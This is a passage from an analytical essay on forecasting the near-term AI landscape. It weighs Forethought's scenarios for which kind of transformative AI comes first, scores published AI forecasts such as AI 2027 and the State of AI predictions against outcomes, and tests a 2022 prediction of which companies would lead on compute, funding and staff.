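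Features of the landscape don't change independently. A financial crash could ruin the leading company and also cut off money for the training method it relied on, or a new training method could let a newcomer take the lead. Some periods are also more turbulent than others, and nobody knows in advance which will come next. Suppose there is an even chance that the coming years are calm, with yearly chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, or turbulent, with chances of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.55. The averages are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

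| What has to last | Two years | Nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Training method only, independent changes | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| All three, independent changes | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Training method only, calm or turbulent years | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| All three, calm or turbulent years | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The detailed plan's chance of lasting still falls much faster than the simple plan's, but its chance of lasting nine years is about 13 times what it was. To match the simple plan, it now has to do only about 15 times as much good when it works. Almost all of its chance of lasting comes from the calm case, so the plan deserves more confidence if all three features last the first two years, which raises the probability that the period is calm from 50% to 83%. But because the features are linked, one shock could ruin all three, and a funder who backs three projects, each relying on a different feature, has spread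 the risk less than it seems.

Both versions treat every year as bringing the same amount of change. But if AI is improving fast enough to become transformative within two years, those years could bring more upheaval than usual. The yearly chances of things staying the same would then be too high in the situation the nearcast is meant to cover.

### When AI changes the landscape first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) develops this objection. AI will probably change many things, and earlier changes may alter who holds power, what people think of AI and which tools they have before the most dangerous systems arrive. Forethought therefore wants more attention to the order of the changes, and describes three possible paths.

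On the path it calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. The world then suddenly faces systems far beyond human ability, while key institutions are still much as they are today. This is close to Karnofsky's nearcast. The priorities on this path would be preparing to automate safety research and perhaps preparing for a coordinated slowdown. People could leave many other problems until superintelligent AI could help with them.

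On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents first drive growth across many industries. People learn by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability, while some owners become enormously rich and large numbers of workers lose their jobs. Research speeds up but still needs humans, and the intelligence explosion comes later. By then AI is a much bigger political issue and quite different groups may be in power. These changes might make plans that need strong political will realistic, but they might also make plans built around today's officials useless. Forethought also suggests preparing for governments that can't keep up with private companies.

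The last path is "epistemics first", in which AI initially changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background of platforms they already use. This could help those who use the right systems understand their situation far better than anyone can now and make large-scale agreements easier to reach, but the same systems could also mislead many people. Someone who expected this path would lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination and rely less on today's ways of making collective decisions.

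Forethought worries that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed. Karnofsky had chosen to study the scenario partly because it is easy to picture. The two positions are partly compatible, since a simple case is a sensible place to begin an analysis. But being easy to picture doesn't make a scenario more likely, and people can easily skip the later step that Karnofsky planned, asking how reality might diverge from it.

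The disagreement depends partly on whether AI can advance too quickly for earlier versions to spread. Forethought thinks this unlikely, because technology rarely improves in large jumps and today's systems already seem close to what the earlier changes would need. A footnoted version of its essay, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that roughly a billion people were using chatbots every week about three years after ChatGPT appeared. Some technologies don't need many users, since automated forecasts, for example, could reach the public through journalists, as satellite data does through weather reports.

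Defenders of the silent path can answer that few people will be ready for it, so those who are will have unusual leverage. Forethought agrees that this path is neglected but applies Cotton-Barratt's argument differently. Only people living before the first transformation can prepare for it, while later people, and perhaps huge numbers of AI workers, can deal with what follows. Forethought also doubts that anyone is well placed to help on the silent path, because the proposed interventions often seem underwhelming, though it calls this a subjective judgement.

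The events of 2026 don't show which path the world is on. One developer's revenue rose fivefold within about six months, which is hard to call a modest impact, but growth of 4.3% is far from a turbocharged economy. Much of the investment went into building AI, which could happen on any of the paths, and OpenAI's progress in automating research would also fit the silent path. Forethought itself doesn't think that concentrating on the silent path is clearly wrong. Its argument applies most strongly against plans that need today's officials and institutions to be in place when the most powerful systems arrive, because that assumption is fairly safe only on the silent path.

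## How published forecasts of the near future have scored

Nobody can score a nearcast until transformative AI arrives, but many other published forecasts gave dates that have already passed. The forecasters used five main methods, some of which suit questions about companies and governments much better than others.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as a company's revenue, along its recent path. It needs numbers, so it can help predict the speed of progress but is little help in predicting which agency will oversee AI. For forecasts about companies and officials, the nearest equivalent is to predict no change, and the argument for tailored work rests on roughly that prediction.

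A panel can forecast almost any question, because it only needs people willing to answer. Many panels include superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or did very well on a public forecasting site.

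On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. That price is hard to beat. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench would have done better by copying the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. But a market works only if enough people want to bet on the question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) complains that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions.

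Written scenarios describe one possible future in detail. They can show how a company's lead, a rival country and a president's decision affect one another, which a list of separate probabilities can't. But the author has to choose one path even where several are about equally likely, and readers can't tell how confident the author is in each detail. Yearly lists of predictions are easier to grade because each prediction has a deadline, though their writers choose the questions and usually grade the results themselves.

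Someone planning tailored work needs a conditional forecast, such as who will be in the lead if transformative AI arrives in 2028. Published scores almost always concern unconditional forecasts. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### Speed of progress

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a study with 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. The participants underestimated AI progress. On three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters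 gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

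Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. These results give some support for expecting the world to stay much the same for two or three years, though the questions were mostly about technology and weapons, not about who would lead in AI.

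Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and reached a similar conclusion about speed. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. A listener who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate.

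A group that forecast only 2025 came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people recruited by a forecasting website, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills.

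The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The experts in the time horizon row belong to the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, and their answers are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

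| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Median of 421 people, about a year ahead | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Median panel expert, April-May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
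| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Median of 421 people, about a year ahead | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel, yet he expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the 421 had expected for the end of 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older rate. He often guessed halfway between, and he blames much of his error on this, because progress stayed fast. Other forecasters may have made the same judgement, in which case many of the misses across benchmarks come from one mistake.

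The time-horizon forecast depends heavily on which trend people extend. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. To reach only 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. Earlier in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A four-month doubling time gives about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six hours, which he considered on track in October.

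Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. In the first rounds of the expert panel in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow.

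Forecasts of AI's effects on society were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The 421 forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that GDP and employment would show no large effect yet.

There is little evidence that the people who forecast the last few years best are also better at predicting when transformative AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Among the 421, those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. The experts on the current panel give a median date of 2050 for AI that can outdo a top-tenth professional at nearly all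 non-physical work, assuming most panellists agree this century that it exists. Their recent underestimates are a reason to move that date earlier, but we can't calculate from them by how much.

### Two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and inference scaling, which means using more computing power on each answer. He also foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date might take the story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

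Alexander was by then working with Kokotajlo on a sequel, so he isn't a neutral judge, and a list of four successes isn't a score without a count of the failures. Still, the four are unusually varied, with two about methods, one about what a government would do, and one about the cost of training. Only the forecast about cost could have come from extending a trend. Most of the scored panels never asked about details like the other three.

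The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), can be scored more strictly. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, until a US president has to decide what to do about superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote one period at a time up to the ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They thought 2027 was the most likely year at the time, though their median dates were somewhat later.

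In February 2026, two of AI 2027's authors graded the scenario's first months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each number in the scenario, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. Their overall estimate was about 65%. A simple average of the scores would have been 75%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they thought this gave the topic too much weight.

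By mid-2025, the best score on one programming benchmark had risen by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13. AI was also speeding up AI research less than forecast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The grade then rose as more data came in. The same authors gave a preliminary figure of 75% in July, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90% in August. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to a new METR estimate, which implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. By that estimate, the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a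 4% chance.

AI's contribution to research is probably the number in *AI 2027* that matters most for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, but it is hard to measure. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times, and it was only guessing that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The *AI 2027* forecasters still changed their forecasts a good deal, and METR's report was the largest single reason. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

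The change affects the choice between tailored and broad work. At Kokotajlo's earlier probability of 28%, tailored work had to gain 2.6 times as much in the early scenario as it lost in the later ones to be the better choice. The required ratio falls to 1.9 at 35% and to 0.5 at 65%. These forecasters also lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them in 2026, so the forecast behind a two-year plan may change several times before the plan is finished.

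In his review, Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. The review is only a partial outside check, because its figure for the scenario's overall pace, 70% to 90%, comes from the authors' own calculation.

The scenario was less accurate about the gap between companies. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo later judged the real gap between the top American companies to be zero to two months. A reader replied that it hardly made sense to speak of a single leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. By October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) was describing a "three-lab race" in which Anthropic led one ranking and Google another.

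A scenario in which one company has a six-month lead assumes, as Karnofsky's plan for Magma does, that the company has time to delay. Companies in a close race don't have that time. This error barely affects the scenario's score for pace, which is based on numbers such as revenue and computing power. The score also doesn't show that the revenue comparison switched companies. The scenario's authors checked their 2025 figure against OpenAI, and Todd checked the 2026 figure against Anthropic.

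The scenario's president can't be scored yet, because the main decisions come in 2027.

### Companies, countries, training methods and policies

The investor Nathan Benaich and his co-authors end each annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and grade them in the following year's edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which is a score of 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The ten from 2025 did worse than average, with two hits, five partly right and three misses.

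A hit rate measures skill only if we know how hard the questions were. The authors say they prefer to predict unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and point out that predicting nothing unusual would score well. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament, which supports this point. They give no probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were overconfident.

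Their breakdown by topic covers the reports from 2018 to 2024. The scores below give half credit for partly correct predictions and omit three topics with three predictions each.

| Topic | Score | Hits | Partials | Misses | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
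| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The authors conclude that they predict technology and its builders better than they predict dealmakers and governments. For governments, the table hardly supports this. Policy scored higher than research, and the low score for geopolitics comes from four predictions. Industry and research combined score 67%, and policy and geopolitics combined score 55%, but changing one of the ten policy and geopolitics verdicts from a miss to a hit would raise the 55% to 65%.

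The few forecasts about training methods have done well. Kokotajlo made two in 2021, and in March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far. Developers were already using them when he wrote, so his success is evidence that methods persist for a year and a half, not that people can predict new ones. The research predictions in the table cover many subjects besides training.

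The 75% on industry is only weak evidence that forecasters can predict which companies will matter, because it covers adoption, products and company behaviour. Few of the scored forecasts say which company will be ahead. Benaich's team correctly predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would fail to buy its rival Arm. But they list "the right trend and the wrong protagonist" as a common kind of failure, and give a prediction about Apple running AI on its own devices as the clearest example. Such a failure would be especially damaging for tailored work, because a person who has built relationships at the wrong company gains nothing from having the trend right. The graded forecasts are too few to show how well anyone can predict the leaders, though the list that Simeon Campos published in 2022 allows a closer test.

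A company can also make a forecast impossible to score by changing its own rules. The 421 forecasters gave a median probability of 40% that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could persuade people too well. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its framework, so the question had no answer. A researcher who had designed a test to fit that category would have faced a similar problem.

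Too few forecasts about countries have been graded to judge their accuracy, and several of those were wrong about timing. In 2018 Benaich's team predicted that within a year access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction would still have been very useful to someone starting a career in chip policy in 2018, though a project that had to finish in 2019 would have come too early.

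*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series predicting human-level AI by 2027, contains a clearer mistake, the prediction that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates that prediction as wrong, three other major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader thinks the mistake weakens the essays' geopolitical argument. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have since supplied many of the strongest open models.

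Larger surveys about countries forecast dates that are still far off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* asked foreign policy specialists in 2026 how they expected the most advanced AI to be distributed by 2035. The specialists disagreed on almost everything, so at least some will turn out to be badly wrong.

Six graded policy predictions are also too few to draw conclusions from, and one from 2025 shows why even a good forecast may be hard to use. Benaich's team expected a backlash against data centres in the US to affect the 2026 elections. Opposition to data centres did become a campaign issue, but the State of AI Report marks the prediction as only partly right because it also required an effect on the results. The forecast was still useful to a campaigner who needed to know only that the issue was coming, but less so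 to a candidate's adviser who needed to know whether it would change the results.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

All of these scores concern forecasts up to about three years ahead. For longer periods, most of the evidence is about politics and comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected and scored experts' predictions for two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reported that the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years out.

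Skill can extend the useful range of a forecast, though still to less than a year. In the tournament that identified the superforecasters, their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

Five years isn't a fixed limit either. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts were about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie, both of which seldom change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster as the period lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage even over the shorter periods.

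Nuclear programmes take years to build and leave signs that a specialist can learn to recognise, whereas a border may hold for decades and then move within a few weeks. By analogy, forecasts about AI should stay accurate longest where change requires slow, visible preparation, such as building chip factories. The lead among AI companies looks more like a border, since a single release can shift it from one company to another.

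## Which companies: Campos's list of 2022 tested

Even if the lead keeps changing, it may pass among the same few companies. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace published *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a post that predicted which companies would be in contention for the lead. The post didn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The ideas were Campos's, and Ace wrote the first draft from his explanations.

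Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had recently argued that the right actions mostly don't depend on when AGI comes. Campos disagreed and gave separate predictions and strategies for AGI before and after 2030. He chose 2030 partly because it was easy to remember, and said his claims about AGI before 2030 were more likely to be true the sooner it came.

Campos expected that if AGI came before 2030, one of the fewer than 15 companies already working on it would build it. People should then tailor their work to those companies, by persuading their researchers to take the risks seriously and by improving how the companies govern themselves. If AGI came later, more companies would be competing, so winning over any one of them would do less good, and building a larger safety community and working with governments would look better.

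### What the percentages mean

The post uses percentages in two ways. Some are ordinary conditional probabilities. Campos thought that if AGI arrived before 2030, there was an 85% chance that an organisation already trying in 2022 would build it. Other percentages compare a strategy's promise under early and late AGI. For example, he was 85% confident that promoting a "security mindset" in AI companies is more promising if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes after. A strategy could get 85% and be only slightly better in the early case, or be poor in both.

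A commenter complained that advice such as "Build the AI safety community in China" can't be true or false, so it was unclear what the probability referred to. The commenter added that, even on Campos's explanation, the number didn't tell people how much larger the returns to community building would be, which is what they would want to know. Campos replied that a vague probability at least shows how confident he is, but conceded that numbers can make claims look more serious than they are.

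The commenter was right about the strategies, because the choice between tailored and broad work depends on how much better one is than the other. The predictions about companies and computing power are clearer and can be checked against events.

Even so, nobody can score the 85% until people agree that AGI exists. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. If they are right, the prediction came true with a company from the top of Campos's ranking; otherwise it stays open until 2030. Meanwhile, we can check whether the companies now closest to AGI were already trying to build it in 2022.

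### What became of the companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three leaders of December 2026, had each trained large language models before Campos's post appeared, so all three fit his list. But a list of up to 15 candidates had room for almost every serious developer of the time, so it does little to help someone decide whose staff to get to know. Campos's ranking within the list is more useful. He put OpenAI and DeepMind first, the big technology firms known as FAANG (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google) next, and recently created labs last, naming Adept, Inflection, Character, Cohere and Keen Technologies.

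Three of the five lost their leaders within 20 months. Goldman (2024) reported in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* that Microsoft hired much of Inflection's workforce in March 2024, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June and, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, took two thirds of its staff. Google hired Character's founders in August. Character was worth $1 billion in 2023 with no revenue. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* describes how, after the deal, the company moved from building its own large models to adapting other people's.

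Cohere still makes models, mainly for businesses. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha. The deal reportedly values the combined firm at $20 billion. Cohere's 2025 revenue was $240 million, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic took in about 70 times as much in one quarter of 2026.

The game programmer John Carmack founded Keen Technologies. In his talk *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), hosted by the Canadian research institute Amii, he described a robot that learns to play a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, left Keen in July 2026 to start his own lab.

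Campos was therefore right to rank these five low. But his ranking doesn't name Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. His list of recent labs, the group he thought least likely to succeed, ends in "etc.", which may include Anthropic. Someone who used the ranking to decide where to build contacts would have chosen two of today's three leaders but probably ignored Anthropic.

Campos's reasoning held up better than his ranking. He thought newcomers would struggle because the leading labs had accumulated software and tricks that nobody could reproduce in a couple of years. In a footnote, he added that researchers who leave a leading lab take much of this knowledge with them, and that their start-ups usually lack computing power and money. Anthropic had the knowledge and then found the money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending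 on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Companies founded after Campos's post have come fairly close to those on his list. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it was using about a third as much computing power as OpenAI. Moonshot, also founded in 2023, makes the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind the leading models. Neither company has overtaken those on the list, so Campos's prediction has held.

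### Why it is hard to join the leaders

Training a leading model costs too much for most organisations, though estimates of the cost differ widely. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, still shows costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run in July 2026 would cost about 65 times as much as GPT-4's in early 2023. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg found only a tenfold rise in Epoch AI's database, to hundreds of millions of dollars, but the database covers only some models and may be missing the most expensive runs.

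The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. A company trying to discover new techniques itself would have to pay for much of that too.

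Researchers and engineers are another large expense, accounting for 29% to 49% of development costs for the models Epoch AI studied. Their expertise is roughly the accumulated know-how that Campos had in mind. Unlike chips, staff can leave for a competitor and take that know-how with them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip. OpenAI was using 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.62 million. The three largest users were also the three companies with the best models a year later. This is a weak test, because the estimates came out only in September 2026 and the plausible ranges for Anthropic and Meta overlap substantially.

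The number of chips a company uses is a better guide to whether it will lead than the number it owns. The five largest owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and only Google has one of the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Anyone who expected the companies with the most money and equipment to lead would have overrated Amazon and Meta, which are both in Campos's middle group.

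A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use, needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Large data centres take about two years to build, so outsiders can see much of the capacity for 2028 while it is under construction. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as much as the largest known site today. Outsiders can therefore tell about two years ahead who will own the computing power, but the owner may rent it to another company at much shorter notice.

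Revenue increasingly pays for all this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. A company with more customers can rent more computing power to train its next model. A newcomer without revenue has to persuade investors to pay for that computing power, as Inflection and Character did for a while.

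### Whether computing power has stayed centralised

Campos gave a 60% chance that if AGI arrived before 2030, computing power would still be centralised at the time. He was thinking of the supply chain, in which very few companies make the machines and run the factories that produce advanced chips. He hoped that people could persuade suppliers to build safety mechanisms into the chips.

Chip design has spread out a little. Google holds about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that runs on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google-designed chips in its own hands therefore provide about 19% of the total. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so a safety mechanism on Nvidia's chips alone would miss much of its work. The kind of effort Campos wanted would now need to persuade at least three designers,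 which is harder than persuading one but still feasible.

Epoch AI calculated that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This isn't quite what Campos predicted, since a few companies could own most chips even if many made them. He also didn't say how much concentration would count as centralised. But a few companies still dominate both design and ownership, so his prediction looks right so far, and the 60% probability he gave it looks cautious.

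The leading developers may also take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years, making it harder for anyone else to catch up. Campos expected the opposite in the longer run, and thought more than 50 companies might be in the race by 2030. Probably fewer than 50 will have enough chips to compete for the lead by then, though that many may well be training models.

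Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent chips to the developers, and they would probably still own most of the chips if Anthropic and OpenAI swapped rankings. People who want to influence AI through its hardware can rely less on guessing which developer will be ahead if they work with these owners.

### What can change the order

Which companies lead can change when founders and senior researchers leave. Some left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which became a leading company. Others left Inflection and Character for Microsoft and Google, and the field lost two potential leaders. Such moves don't require a new data centre and may give outsiders no warning, though personal relationships may survive them.

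Mergers can change a company's purpose. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which has begun renting out its computing power to other developers. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of the larger one next to it. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or about half the computing power xAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX is also expanding the second site, so it hasn't given up on its own models. But anyone who looked only at who was building in Memphis would have credited xAI with computing power that now goes to a rival.

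A fall in the markets could remove a leading developer. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that until Anthropic went public in November, one bear market would have been enough to make either Anthropic or OpenAI fall behind. The share sale and a private placement raised $107 billion, although the price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion. OpenAI can't yet raise money on the public markets, and its operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable.

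In August, Hutcheson (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the next constraint on the leading developers (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*). Investors later showed that they would pay a quarter less than expected for Anthropic. Epoch AI had also projected in June that the five big owners' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow by the end of 2026, so they too would depend more on borrowing or savings. A crash could therefore hurt several leading companies at once. Google is probably the least exposed, because it has its own chips and a large business outside AI.

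Followers can also catch up by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which can save much of the cost of deciding what to teach it. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Followers can also learn from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of leading models.

If copying lets a follower skip many experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of its research computing. Denain and Wu found a share of 23% at MiniMax and 10% at OpenAI, as expected. But the share was only 12% at Z.ai, another Chinese follower, and MiniMax's share could be as low as 12% without its video models. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less than OpenAI, at $141 million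 and $216 million over a year, but their models were also less capable.

Open weights shorten the advantage further. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026. Which companies will matter therefore depends on the danger. If the danger comes from whoever first builds a system that can do AI research by itself, that developer will probably be one of three companies. If it comes from misuse of a capability, the relevant group could include several more developers and a great many users within half a year of the first company reaching that capability.

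### The leading group and the leader

To track how long companies stay in the leading group, the table lists the three companies with the best general-purpose language models publicly described by December of each of four years. It counts DeepMind as part of Google, which has owned it since 2014.

| December of | Three best developers | Still there from the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google, OpenAI, Facebook | – |
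| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 2 of 3 |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 3 of 3 |
| 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 of 3 |

Two of the three leaders of 2019 were still leaders seven years later, and the group hasn't changed since 2022. But the early rows involve some judgement. Including OpenAI in 2019 is partly hindsight, because its GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text but Microsoft and Baidu did better on tests of reading comprehension. In 2022, Microsoft had about as good a claim to third place as Anthropic, because of a large model it built with Nvidia. With the least stable choices, which replace OpenAI with Baidu in 2019 and Anthropic with Microsoft in 2022, only one of the three leaders lasted from 2019 to 2022, and two of the three from 2022 to 2024.

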